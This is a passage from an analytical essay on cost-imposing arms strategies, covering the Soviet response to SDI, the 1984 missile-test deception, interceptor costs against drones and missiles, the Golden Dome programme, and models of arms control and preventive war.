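The second, Kontseptsiya-R ("Concept R"), brought together weapons for destroying the satellites that a space-based shield would depend on. Its main projects, Kontakt and an improved version of an existing anti-satellite system, dated from 1984 or earlier.

Soviet officials estimated that Kontseptsiya-R would cost about 5 percent as much as D-20 and less than 1 percent as much as SK-1000. The comparison with SK-1000 exaggerates the difference in cost between answering SDI and copying it, because SK-1000 included the space shuttle and ordinary satellites. The comparison with D-20 is fairer, though D-20 also included many older projects. The estimate leaves out Protivodeystviye, but it still fits the ratio of ten to one or more that Lambeth and Lewis had calculated from a different starting point.

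The Soviet Union did not have to pay for most of its cheap response to SDI. Protivodeystviye was a contingency plan in case arms talks failed or the United States left the 1972 treaty, and Soviet designers expected to put its measures into the next generation of missiles in the mid-1990s. The country dissolved before then. Only three of the anti-SDI projects had reached flight tests by 1990: the improved anti-satellite system, Naryad-V, and Albatros, a vehicle that could glide through the atmosphere to avoid missile defences.

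### How a threat helps the rival's arms makers

Podvig's documents show why the Soviet Union approved a large programme even though its own scientists had given it good reason to doubt the programme. Reagan's speech helped arms designers win money for existing projects, much as the American anti-satellite tests had helped the makers of Kontakt. Officials who doubted the threat would have had to explain why the country should do nothing. Yonas quotes M. I. Gerasev, an expert at a Soviet institute that studied the United States, who remembered "zealots who greeted Reagan's SDI with open arms".

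The Albatros project shows how this worked in one design bureau. The bureau had built two important families of Soviet missiles, but by the mid-1980s it was the only missile bureau without an intercontinental missile in development. Podvig writes that Albatros was its way of getting one. The bureau presented the project's glider as a means of defeating the American shield and won approval for it in February 1987. The government cancelled the missile in 1989 but kept the glider, which Russia tested again in 2004 as an answer to later American defences.

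An initiator who wants to exhaust a rival may get it to spend money even if the rival's experts think the threat is empty, but only part of that money counts as induced spending. Suppose a project costs 10 billion roubles and has a 50 percent chance of approval, and an American announcement raises the chance to 80 percent. The expected induced spending is 30 percent of 10 billion, or 3 billion roubles, although the documents would record a 10 billion rouble project justified by the American threat.

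The same mechanism can harm the initiator. Podvig concludes that SDI mostly emboldened the people in Moscow who benefited from confrontation. Some of their projects, such as weapons for blinding American satellites, would have made nuclear war harder to avoid. The Foreign Ministry tried several times in 1989 and 1990 to cancel the improved anti-satellite system, but its makers replied that the country needed it against SDI's satellites or as a bargaining chip. It entered service in April 1991, eight months before the Soviet Union dissolved.

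Lambeth and Lewis had expected the General Staff to restrain such lobbying and produce a fairly disciplined response. The papers from 1985 show that the industry wrote the programme and the leadership approved it. By 1987 the leadership had more control, because it now had estimates of what countermeasures could do and a dialogue with Washington that gave it something to lose.

### Reykjavik and the missile treaty

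Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986 and came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons. Gorbachev would agree only if the United States confined SDI testing to laboratories for ten years. Reagan refused, and the meeting ended without an agreement.

Podvig found no sign in the documents that Soviet leaders ever considered trading missiles for an end to SDI, although some people have read Gorbachev's offer as such a trade and as proof that SDI worked. Soviet leaders wanted the reductions for their own reasons, but thought them unsafe if the United States was building a missile defense. On this reading, SDI made it harder for Gorbachev to get reductions he already wanted.

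Podvig applies the same reasoning to the Soviet decision in late 1984 to return to arms talks. Lambeth and Lewis thought SDI had been pivotal in bringing the Soviets back. But according to Podvig, the Soviet military and arms industry did not specifically consider SDI's effects until about 1985, and Soviet positions on the main issues had barely changed since 1983. The talks restarted because the United States made a concession and agreed to include space weapons.

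Gorbachev may also have wanted limits on SDI in order to restrain his own arms makers. Podvig writes that the political leaders could not resist the arms industry's pressure to match the American effort, and were not confident they could control the industry. An agreement to keep research in the laboratory would have given them a reason to refuse its demands. Yonas came to a similar view, and guesses that at Reykjavik Gorbachev was thinking about the launch of Skif-DM, though it was still seven months away.

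Early in 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that an agreement on intermediate-range missiles depend on limits to SDI. He and Reagan signed the treaty in Washington that December, without any limits on SDI. According to Westwick, Gorbachev told Reagan there, "I think you're wasting money. I don't think it will work."

Podvig credits the countermeasure programmes with giving Soviet leaders the confidence to do this. That is less certain because the Defence Council did not consider the programmes until July 1987, months after Gorbachev had separated the two issues. The work that began after Reykjavik may have taught the leaders enough by the winter to give them that confidence. Or they may have dropped the demand because it was not working, and treated the countermeasures as reassurance.

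Soviet objections to SDI continued after the treaty. Westwick points out that Moscow still made cuts in long-range missiles conditional on limits to SDI until 1989. This made SDI an obstacle to the larger agreement for about four years. By 1989, American spending on beam weapons was falling, and the programme had shifted towards small rocket interceptors.

### The evidence of alarm

Podvig concludes that the Soviet response probably caused no measurable strain on the economy. He found few new projects, most of which never got beyond research on paper. Because he distrusts Soviet cost figures, he judged the scale of the response from evidence such as flight tests and deployed equipment. This method would detect a crash programme to build a shield, but it would be much less likely to detect several thousand good engineers spending three years on research that produced nothing. Such engineers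 were scarce in a country that was trying to modernize its electronics and machine tools.

His finding is also consistent with a small American advantage. If the Soviet economy was half the size of the American one, $15 billion of induced Soviet spending would have been as heavy a burden as SDI's $30.4 billion was on the United States. Spread over the Soviet Union's last seven years, $15 billion would have been less than 0.1 percent of its output a year, and would probably not show up in documents about individual projects.

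However, there is strong evidence that SDI worried Gorbachev. Before Reykjavik he told colleagues that the country risked being drawn into "an arms race that is beyond our strength". Yonas quotes Gorbachev's military advisers as telling him that the Soviet Union was four or five years behind in research on space-based defences, and that the Americans hoped to let through no more than one missile in a thousand. Velikhov recalled that Soviet negotiators and military experts expected American weapons in space by 1990.

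These statements support part of the case for SDI. Gorbachev feared the cost of a new race, which gave him a reason to seek agreements. But he was trying to avoid that cost, so the statements are evidence that SDI helped persuade him, not that it exhausted the Soviet Union. He also described the existing arms race as at the limit of Soviet capacity, so he had reason to want cuts even without SDI.

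Soviet leaders worried about more than money. Westwick argues that they feared "space-strike weapons", meaning lasers in orbit that could hit targets on the ground with almost no warning. Gorbachev wrote to Reagan in June 1985 that SDI was a new offensive weapon. Two American analysts calculated that year that lasers powerful enough for missile defence could set cities on fire. Advisers from the National Academy of Sciences told the State Department that the idea was feasible but much less useful than nuclear weapons. Moscow could therefore fear SDI even if it believed that the shield would fail and that defeating it would cost nothing.

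Soviet participants disagreed about the effect of SDI. Velikhov called the idea that SDI was important in the Soviet collapse a historic injustice, and Roald Sagdeev, the head of the Soviet space research institute, called it nonsense. Both had argued against SDI in the 1980s, so they had reason to say they had been right. M. A. Gareev, a senior general, said that the Soviet Union had spent "tens of times more resources" than the Americans. If accurate, this would be a serious problem for Podvig's argument. But Gareev was talking about a field of weapons in which he said the Soviets had carried out a successful test in the 1970s, so at least some of the spending was not a response to SDI.

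Oleg Baklanov, who ran the Soviet space industry and later the whole military industry, thought the Americans would be the ones to overspend. He expected a shield in space to require "enormous and ultimately worthless expenditures" while his engineers worked on countermeasures. He said this in a 1999 interview, long after SDI ended, but his account matches the purpose of the countermeasure programmes.

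SDI might also have affected Soviet politics without costing the Soviet Union much money. The arms industry had promised to match the Americans, but its most ambitious project, Skif-DM, fell into the Pacific. If that failure discredited the people who wanted a high-technology arms race, SDI helped the reformers by provoking the attempt. Gorbachev replaced much of the military leadership in 1987, which fits this explanation. But his opportunity came two weeks after the launch, when a West German teenager flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square. Gorbachev had also turned against testing in space before Skif-DM flew, and Baklanov remained influential enough to help lead the attempted coup against him in August 1991.

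The historian John Lewis Gaddis made the strongest claim, writing that SDI may have pushed the Soviets "over the edge". Yonas, who knew how little the programme had achieved by 1986, compared this to knocking over a sumo wrestler with a feather. He came to believe that SDI had blocked an agreement to abolish nuclear weapons while the Cold War was ending for other reasons.

### The test that was supposed to fool Moscow

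In 1993 four former Reagan administration officials told the New York Times that the Pentagon had faked SDI's progress to mislead the Soviet Union. According to the Los Angeles Times' summary of the story, *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*, they said the deception had helped persuade Moscow to spend tens of billions of dollars on countering SDI. Scientists on the project also said the Pentagon had rigged a missile interception in 1984 to secure funding from Congress. If the officials' account is true, the deception would be a planned and successful cost-imposing strategy.

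The test was the last of four in the Army's Homing Overlay Experiment, which tested whether an interceptor could destroy a dummy warhead by colliding with it. Congress asked the GAO to investigate. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) confirmed that a deception plan had existed. For the first two tests, in 1983, the Army had prepared to make a near miss look like a hit to influence Soviet perceptions and the arms control talks. The plan did not affect the result of either test, and the Pentagon dropped it before the third.

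The GAO found that the 1984 interception was real. The interceptor had steered itself with its infrared sensor, and the collision had destroyed the target without an explosive charge. But the Army had made the target easier for the sensor to detect. The Pentagon did not tell Congress about this or the earlier deception plan.

The GAO's investigation shows that some American officials were willing to deceive Moscow about missile defence. It does not connect the deception with SDI's origins, because the first of the tests was in February 1983, a month before Reagan's speech. The deception's stated purpose was to affect negotiations, and the GAO's findings do not cover Soviet spending. The figure of tens of billions in extra Soviet spending comes from unnamed officials, who were in a poor position to know what the Soviet Union would have spent otherwise.

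Even if they were right, the sum was too small to break the Soviet economy. If the deception and SDI together had induced $50 billion of Soviet spending between 1984 and the end of 1991, that would have been a good return on $30.4 billion. But it would have been only about $7 billion a year, or 0.3 percent of Soviet output, when the country was already spending something like 15 percent of output on its armed forces.

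## Cheap answers to expensive weapons

Soviet officials expected their countermeasures to SDI to cost a small fraction of what copying it would have cost. Cost-imposing strategies probably fail most often in this way, when the target finds a cheap way to counter an expensive weapon and the initiator ends up overspending.

Suppose again that the initiator's economy produces 100 units a year and the target's produces 50. The initiator spends 2 units, or 2 percent of its output, on a new aircraft. It expects the target to build a similar aircraft for 3 units, or 6 percent of the target's output. But the target finds that 0.5 units of better missiles would do the job well enough. Buying them takes 1 percent of its output, so the target bears half as much strain as the initiator. The strategy could have worked only if every adequate reply cost the target more than 1 unit, which is 2 percent of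 its output.

In general, a move imposes costs only while the cheapest adequate reply takes a larger share of the target's output than the move took of the initiator's:

cheapest adequate reply ÷ target's output > cost of the move ÷ initiator's output

This means a burden ratio above 1, calculated with the cheapest adequate reply instead of the one the initiator hoped for. Whether a reply is adequate depends on the target's goal. A country that needs only a few of its nuclear missiles to get through can settle for a cheaper reply than one that needs most of them to arrive. The condition can also hold for a decade and then fail because somebody invents a cheaper reply. If the initiator then spends money to restore its advantage, it has swapped roles with the target, because it is now responding to the target's spending.

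American bombers may have met the condition. Ekman put the initial price of the main American bombers and tankers at about $128 billion in 1987 dollars, and Weinberger put the cost of Soviet surface-to-air missiles alone at $120 billion. If the Soviet economy was half the size of the American one, the missiles were nearly twice as heavy a burden on it as the bombers and tankers were on the American economy. Both figures leave out a great deal, and the bombers did not cause all of that Soviet spending. But the Soviet Union had a 12,000-mile border to guard and never found a cheap substitute for guarding it. In missile defence, the United States has the large area to protect.

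### Chinese missiles and American defences

In January 2012 the Pentagon published planning guidance that shifted its attention towards Asia. Krepinevich and his colleagues found no sign, there or anywhere else, that the United States was pursuing a cost-imposing strategy. That year Mahnken called for one against China, and Representative Randy Forbes proposed an amendment ordering the Pentagon to study such strategies. The idea also came up in the Pentagon's four-yearly strategy review and at DARPA, its research agency, which considered it while looking for new ways to control the air. Ekman, who records all this, noticed that nobody treated cost imposition as the main reason for a decision, and that some managers used the phrase to mean saving money.

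The Pentagon's 2022 National Defense Strategy used "cost imposition" to mean making aggression expensive, which is closer to deterrence than to the earlier meaning of making a rival overspend in peacetime. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous weapons within two years to offset China's advantage in numbers. The debate over how to burden China had also become partly about how to avoid paying more than China did.

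Ekman saw this problem in 2014, when he compared American and Chinese air forces in three areas. He thought the United States had poor prospects of imposing costs through missiles. In December 2012 China had more than 1,100 short-range ballistic missiles opposite Taiwan, and by one RAND estimate between 60 and 200 of them could have put most of Taiwan's fighter bases out of action. Taiwan had 22 anti-aircraft missile sites, but only three of its batteries had any ability to stop a ballistic missile.

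A battery of THAAD, an American system that hits ballistic missiles as they descend, cost about $800 million, as did Aegis Ashore, a land-based version of a naval system. A THAAD battery normally holds 48 interceptors, so it can engage 24 missiles if its crew fires two at each. That comes to $33 million per incoming missile, counting the radar and launchers. Ekman calls the Chinese missiles relatively inexpensive but gives no price. If one cost $3 million, China had a cost advantage of eleven to one, or between five and six to one after allowing for an American economy about twice the size of China's. Reloading would have cost less because the radar was already there, but two new interceptors still cost about $26 million.

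This comparison assumes that the United States answers missiles with interceptors. Ekman also recommended cheaper replies, such as stronger aircraft shelters, spare runways, equipment for repairing airfields quickly, and forces spread over more bases. If a shelter cost $5 million, the price of one THAAD battery would buy 160. Shelters might also make some Chinese warheads obsolete, and China would have to pay to replace them. Spreading out is hard because fighters need long runways, fuel and munitions, and few places have all of these. Moving farther away would put American aircraft out of reach of many Chinese missiles, but it would also put them farther from Taiwan.

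Since then China has bought longer-range missiles. The Pentagon's 2024 report on Chinese forces counted about 900 short-range ballistic missiles, fewer than in 2012, but some 1,300 medium-range ones, which can reach American bases in Japan. These cost more than the short-range type, so China's missiles probably have a slightly smaller cost advantage over the interceptors used against them. But interceptors are still expensive. In September 2025 the US Army ordered 1,970 interceptors for the Patriot, its main air-defence system, for $9.8 billion, or about $5 million each.

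By then stocks mattered at least as much as prices. In June 2025 American crews reportedly fired between 100 and 150 THAAD interceptors, more than a year's production, to defend Israel during its twelve-day war with Iran. At about $13 million each, they cost $1.3 billion to $2 billion. The United States was at war with Iran again in 2026, and that summer the American news site Defense One reported that experts thought the country had too few interceptors to deter a war with China. Zerkalo.az's *Республиканцы предложили выделить Пентагону и разведке США $1,1 трлн в 2027 году* describes a Senate bill that November with $40.6 billion for refilling missile stocks. The money would cover Patriot and THAAD, but also attack weapons such as the Tomahawk cruise missile, so only part of it would go to replacing interceptors.

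China may not have intended any of this. Its missiles threaten Taiwan and keep American forces at a distance, which is reason enough to build them. Ekman says only that the contest "may amount to" a Chinese competitive strategy. China also benefits from the absence in the Pacific of the interceptors used against Iran, but it did not plan or pay for that.

Comparing the price of an interceptor with the price of a missile also leaves out the value of what the missile would have destroyed. Spending $26 million to stop a missile is worthwhile if it would otherwise destroy a $100 million fighter, but only as long as the interceptors last. If China fires 60 missiles at a base that can stop 24, the other 36 get through, and some will hit the aircraft that the first interceptors saved. Shelters and interceptors therefore work better together, because sheltered aircraft are harder to destroy and the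 base needs to stop fewer missiles.

### Drones against interceptors

Russia has launched tens of thousands of Shahed-type drones at Ukraine. The Shahed is a small Iranian-designed propeller aircraft that flies to a fixed target and explodes. Outside estimates usually price one at $20,000 to $50,000, although leaked documents suggest that Russia paid several times more for its first batches. If a drone costs $35,000, one $5 million Patriot interceptor costs as much as about 143 drones.

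Ukraine tries hard not to fire Patriots at drones. It uses guns, jamming and cheaper missiles against them, and saves its Patriots mostly for ballistic missiles. Firing two Patriots at a ballistic missile worth perhaps $3 million costs $10 million, a little over three times the missile's price. That ratio still favours Russia, whose economy is more than ten times the size of Ukraine's. But Ukraine's allies supply the Patriots, and their combined economic output is many times Russia's.

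Some of this imbalance is deliberate. Since 2024 Russia has launched large numbers of foam and plywood decoys, known as Gerbera, alongside its armed drones. Many carry no warhead. Some may help Russia find Ukrainian radars, but otherwise they are useful mainly because Ukraine wastes ammunition on them. The decoys are much better evidence of intention than a high cost ratio, which could arise by accident. This evidence comes from wartime, and the peacetime counterpart is the interceptors that other countries are now buying because they have watched this war.

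By 2025 Ukraine had its own cheap answer, with Ukrainian companies making small interceptor drones for a few thousand dollars each. If one costs $3,000 and it takes three to bring down a Shahed, the defender spends $9,000 to destroy a $35,000 weapon. These drones still need radars and trained crews, and they struggle to catch faster, jet-powered attackers, so Russia can respond by spending more on faster drones. Russia has adopted similar defences. In Lenta.ru's *В России прокомментировали подготовку НАТО массированного прорыва российской ПВО* (2026), Alexei Zhuravlev, a senior member of the Russian parliament's defence committee, says that mobile teams with interceptor drones are entering service. He was reassuring readers about NATO, and he also praised the expensive S-500 missile system.

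The sums have been larger in the Middle East. On the night of 13 April 2024, Iran launched about 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles at Israel. An early Israeli estimate put the cost of the defence at 4 to 5 billion shekels, a little over $1 billion, and the cost of the Iranian weapons at perhaps a tenth of that. In the Red Sea, the US Navy had fired about 120 SM-2 and 80 SM-6 interceptors by January 2025, after fifteen months of attacks by the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. The SM-2s cost roughly $2 million each and the SM-6s roughly $4 million, for a total of about $560 million.

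After decades under sanctions with an ageing air force, Iran turned to missiles and drones largely because it could afford them. Its attack in April 2024 was retaliation for an Israeli strike on its consulate in Damascus, and the Houthis said they were acting over the war in Gaza. Both gained from the cost imbalance without needing a plan to exhaust a rival. Mahnken counts al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001 as a cost-imposing strategy against the United States, and there is some direct evidence for this. In a 2004 video, Osama bin Laden boasted that an operation costing $500,000 had cost America more than $500 billion, and spoke of bleeding it into bankruptcy. But he said this three years after the attacks, when the American spending was already known.

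In all these cases, a defender can reasonably object that a commander should compare the interceptor's price with the damage it prevents, not with the price of the attacking weapon. Suppose a drone is about to destroy an electricity substation, and losing the substation would cost $20 million in repairs and blackouts. An interceptor with an 80 percent chance of success prevents $16 million of expected damage, so a $5 million Patriot is worth firing. If the target is a $2 million warehouse, the expected saving is only $1.6 million, and the commander should use something cheaper or let the drone through.

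A shortage of interceptors changes this calculation. If the same Patriot could stop a ballistic missile tomorrow that would otherwise do $50 million of damage, firing it today gives up an expected $40 million. That is more than saving the substation is worth, so Ukraine needs cheap interceptors even when a Patriot would prevent more damage than it costs to buy.

By the same standard, spending a little over $1 billion to defend Israel in April 2024 was probably worthwhile. One target was an air base that housed F-35 fighters, which cost about $100 million each. In the Red Sea, the Navy was protecting destroyers that were each worth about $2 billion and carried some 300 sailors. But a defender can be right to fire every time and still lose the cost competition, as the buyer of Schelling's $100 vest does.

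### Golden Dome

In January 2025, President Trump ordered a defence of the whole United States against missile attack by any rival, including Russia and China. The programme, soon renamed Golden Dome, would connect existing radars and interceptors and add new weapons in space. The country now has 44 interceptors against intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), and the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* argues that even a moderate attack would overwhelm them.

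Trump priced the programme at $175 billion in May 2025. General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, who runs it, now says $185 billion through 2035. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for Congress, put the cost of a system that would carry out Trump's order at about $1.2 trillion over 20 years (*Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System*).

Space-based interceptors account for $743 billion of that. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* quotes CBO's reasoning. The interceptors would have to reach a missile in its first three to five minutes of flight, while its engines are burning. They must orbit at 300 to 500 kilometres to be close enough, and satellites at that height cannot stay above one place. CBO therefore assumes 7,800 in orbit so that about 20 are always within reach of a launch site, enough to fire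 two at each of ten ICBMs. Drag from the thin air would bring each one down in about five years, so the United States would need roughly 30,000 over 20 years, at an average of $22 million each.

A rival could defeat this layer by launching ten more missiles at once. The layer costs about 2.5 percent of one year's American output, assuming output of $30 trillion. The table shows how much each rival would have to spend on its response to use the same share of its own output. Any cheaper response would strain the rival less than the layer strains the United States.

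| Rival | Yearly output, roughly | Break-even reply | Break-even price per missile, for ten missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | $19 trillion | $470 billion | $47 billion |
| Russia | $2.5 trillion | $62 billion | $6.2 billion |
| North Korea | $30 billion | $0.74 billion | $74 million |

No missile costs nearly as much as the sums in the first two rows. By the Pentagon's 2024 estimate, the new American ICBM programme costs about $350 million per deployed missile, including silos and command centres. North Korea's case is closer because its economy is tiny. If its missiles cost more than $74 million each, the layer would strain North Korea more than the United States. Output at market exchange rates understates what Russia and China can buy at home, so their replies are even cheaper for them than the table suggests.

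Russia or China may not need to reply at all. In CBO's judgement, either could already overwhelm such a system with the missiles it has, although it might add more to be sure. If it added none, the initiator would bear the whole cost. Smaller rivals might build more long-range missiles or better countermeasures.

Federal News Network's *Golden Dome cost estimate draws Pentagon pushback* (2026) reports that Guetlein rejected CBO's figure, calling such estimates false and saying they were "not estimating what we're building". A day earlier, David Mosher, who leads CBO's work on national security, had said that the programme office refused to meet his staff. He also said that knowing the Pentagon's plan would not change his estimate, because he had priced the president's order. Both men may be right if the Pentagon is building something much smaller than the order calls for.

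According to Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the first stage of Golden Dome, due by 2028, would mostly connect existing weapons to defend against an attack by a state such as North Korea or a surprise strike on American leaders. Newer technology would follow by 2035. MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years* reports that Guetlein told Congress the space interceptors may never enter production, saying, "If we cannot do it affordably, we will not go into production." El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* also reports him saying that firing multimillion-dollar interceptors at cheaper threats cannot work over the long term.

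Even at a total cost of $185 billion, the exchange looks poor against Russia. Russia would have to spend about $15 billion on its reply for the exchange to break even, far more than ten missiles or a large number of decoys would cost.

Russian officials have objected to Golden Dome without saying what they would build against it. In August 2026 Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, said it included offensive capabilities, according to RIA Novosti's *Гатилов усомнился в оборонительном характере "Золотого купола"* (2026). In October a foreign ministry official, Vorontsov, said the United States would soon put weapons in space, according to RIA Novosti's *США планируют развернуть в космосе средства поражения, заявили в МИД* (2026). China's foreign ministry had made a similar complaint in May 2025 and urged Washington to drop the project. The most specific threat comes from Konstantin Sivkov,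 a reserve naval captain with no official post, who is quoted in Rambler's *Стало известно, как Россия может ответить на «Золотой купол» США* as saying that Russia could enlarge its nuclear forces in proportion if the shield could stop hundreds of warheads.

Russia and China were building weapons suited to countering Golden Dome long before 2025. In March 2018 President Putin presented several Russian ones as answers to American missile defences, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and Avangard, a manoeuvring glider descended from the Soviet Albatros project. The Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 nuclear warheads in 2024 and would have over 1,000 by 2030. Only spending beyond what the two countries had already planned could be attributed to Golden Dome.

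The order that began Golden Dome mentions SDI, but its stated purpose is defence, and Guetlein describes the programme the same way. There is little sign that anyone in Washington meant it to exhaust Russia or China, and little sign that Moscow or Beijing tried to draw the United States into it. Russia and China would benefit if it went ahead at the cost CBO estimates, because they already have most of what they would need to counter it cheaply.

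Congress had provided only about $23 billion of that sum by April 2026, less than 0.1 percent of a year's output. In November Senate appropriators cut the 2027 request from $17.5 billion to $9.4 billion, according to the Cato Institute's *Senate Decreases Golden Dome Funds in Recent Appropriations*, whose author wants the programme cancelled. *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a warning from the Republican-led committee that relying on separate party-line budget bills threatened the project. *Golden Dome Caucus chair says building support, funding for missile shield* (Novelly, 2026) quotes Representative Jeff Crank, one of the project's main supporters in Congress, as saying that paying for the war in Iran endangered the shield.

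The argument that a defense is worth its price because of the damage it prevents is strongest for nuclear weapons. Suppose one warhead would kill 500,000 people. American transport regulators value preventing a death at about $13 million, so the deaths alone would be a $6.5 trillion loss. A $1.2 trillion shield would then be worth its price if it cut the chance of such a strike landing in the next 20 years by about 18 percentage points. A $185 billion shield would need to cut it by about 3 points. Whether either reduction is plausible depends on how likely the attack is, and the threat of American retaliation already makes it unlikely.

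The damage a shield prevents also depends on what the rival does next. Russia cannot reuse a drone that Ukraine has shot down, but Russia and China have years to add missiles or decoys before anyone tests Golden Dome, and each addition lowers the number of lives the shield can be expected to save. North Korea has fewer missiles and much less money for new ones, so a small shield against it is easier to justify than a large one against Russia or China. The first stage of Guetlein's plan is close to a small shield of this kind.

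## Refusing, bargaining or attacking: the target's other choices

Besides finding a cheaper weapon, the target of a cost-imposing strategy can refuse to compete, negotiate limits on both sides, or attack before the initiator gets further ahead. Russia and China, for example, don't need to build anything in reply to Golden Dome if the Congressional Budget Office is right that they could already overwhelm it.

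### Refusing to compete

A target can safely refuse to compete while its existing forces can still do their job. James Fearon's *Arming and Arms Races* (2011) models two states that repeatedly decide whether to add a unit of arms and whether to attack. In the simplest version, an attacker wins if it has at least a fixed multiple of the defender's arms, and a state can add one unit before its rival reacts.

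Suppose an attacker needs 1.5 times the target's forces, or 30 units against a target with 20. While the initiator has 28 or fewer, a surprise addition of one unit still leaves it short, and the target can ignore its purchases. Once the initiator has 29, the target has to build again. The initiator can therefore use up the target's margin, but the target won't respond until the initiator has paid for most of the units it lacked.

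Nuclear weapons usually make it easier for a target to refuse to compete. A country that wants 50 warheads to arrive, and expects 300 to survive a first strike, can ignore a missile defense that stops up to 250. China seems to have reasoned roughly this way during the Cold War. It tested its first bomb in 1964, and in the 1990s it still had only about twenty missiles that could reach most of the United States, while the superpowers had thousands. Poverty and slow technical progress, as well as restraint, kept the force small.

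Russian leaders invoke the Soviet collapse when they talk about refusing to race. In February 2019 President Putin told his ministers that Russia would not let anyone draw it into an "expensive arms race". In his address to parliament five years later, he accused the West of trying to wear Russia down as it had worn down the Soviet Union in the 1980s. He said the Soviet military took 13 percent of output at that time.

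Russia's military spending has risen anyway. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put it at about 3.6 percent of output in 2021 and 7.1 percent in 2024, more than half the Soviet figure Putin had warned about. Most of the increase paid for the invasion of Ukraine, so it does not show that an American weapon provoked Russia into overspending. But it does show that a government can recognize the danger of exhaustion and still devote more of its output to a war it chose.

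China's 2019 defence white paper says that the country does not "engage in any nuclear arms race with any other country", and its diplomats still repeat the line. But the Pentagon estimates that China's nuclear stockpile nearly tripled between 2020 and 2024, which looks like racing. The build-up has so far put little strain on China's economy. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that military spending has stayed near 1.7 percent of GDP, because the economy has grown about as fast as the military budget.

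Refusal also requires leaders who can say no to their own arms makers, which the Soviet leadership failed to do over SDI in 1985.

### Why deals to limit arms are rare

Arms competition costs both sides money, so both could gain by agreeing to do less of it. Governments seldom manage this, and the usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) say they think this explanation is incomplete, because a country can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors in.

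In their model, a country weighs the temptation to cheat against the chance of detection. In an invented example, a secret weapons programme costs the country 2 units and has a 20 percent chance of succeeding before its rival can react. Success is worth 100 units more than having no deal, so the programme's expected gain is 18 units. Keeping the deal saves the two sides 40 units in total, and the rival can offer up to all 40 as a reward for compliance. The country loses the reward if the rival discovers the programme or if the programme succeeds, since success reveals it.

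If satellites and spies would catch a failed attempt only 10 percent of the time, the overall chance of losing the reward is 28 percent. The expected loss is 11.2 units, less than 18, so the country cheats. If inspectors raise the chance of detection to 50 percent, the overall chance of losing the reward rises to 60 percent and the expected loss to 24 units, so the country complies and both sides save money.

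Inspections are hard to agree on because inspectors learn more than whether a country is cheating. On a military base, they may also see how to attack it or how weak the rest of the army is. If inspections good enough to catch cheating half the time would also tempt the other side to attack, the inspected country will refuse them. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off, and find that without it a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

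Britain, the United States, Japan and other naval powers limited their battleships in the 1920s and 1930s without inspections, because nobody could build a battleship in secret. The same governments could not agree on limits for aircraft or armies. Civilian factories could switch to making bombers, so France insisted on inspections, and Britain resisted them. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried that they would expose the "bareness of the cupboard". British stocks had run so low that inspections would have shown France how little Britain could do to keep its promise to defend it.

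The superpowers failed to agree to freeze missile numbers in 1964 but reached a limit in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by then could count missile silos without anyone's permission. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles covered mobile launchers that satellites could miss. Washington had first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realized it could not accept them on its own territory. The negotiators settled on access to one missile factory, with a sensor that could recognize a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

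These cases come from arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases for variety, and governments that opposed a deal for other reasons could use inspections as an excuse.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, raises the same doubt. Washington and Moscow extended it in 2021 for five years, according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*. In February 2023 Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. Putin complained that the West wanted to inspect Russian nuclear sites while helping Ukraine to attack Russian bomber bases. His complaint closely resembles the argument Coe and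 Vaynman describe, though the suspension was also a convenient way to punish Washington for arming Ukraine. Russia said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits, which satellites could partly check. The treaty expired in February 2026.

Critics of arms control think the model is too optimistic about what follows detection. A 2026 paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American research group, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to confront violations and goes on observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If so, better inspections do not deter cheating, because being caught has no consequences. In the invented example, halving the chance that the rival acts on a discovery would make cheating worthwhile again even with inspectors in place, since the expected loss would fall from 24 units to 16.

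Some governments also negotiate to gain an advantage. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists advantage as one of three aims, along with disarmament and stability, and finds that the Nixon administration pursued all three in the 1972 treaty on missile defence. A treaty can rule out competition in a field where the rival does better and leave open the fields where it does worse. Marshall wanted American weapons choices to steer competition in the same way.

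An initiator trying to exhaust its rival has less reason to sign a deal ending the competition. Suppose the competition costs the initiator 2 units a year and the target 3. If the initiator values each unit the target loses at more than two-thirds of a unit of its own, it would rather continue, and the target has to offer something more, perhaps a political concession, to end it. An initiator that only wanted to divert or persuade its rival would be easier to satisfy.

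In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty created by a new leader or by unrest can make agreements possible, because rivals who expected deception become willing to take a risk on intrusive inspections. Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 fits this argument, but a target cannot arrange such a change when competing becomes too costly.

### Attacking early

A target that cannot escape the competition by refusing or bargaining may end it by force. In a 1993 model by the political scientist Robert Powell, two states divide their resources each year between arms and consumption, then choose whether to attack. The arms last only a year, so a state has to keep buying them. If deterring the other side takes so much that little is left to consume, a state may do better by gambling on a war that would make the arms unnecessary.

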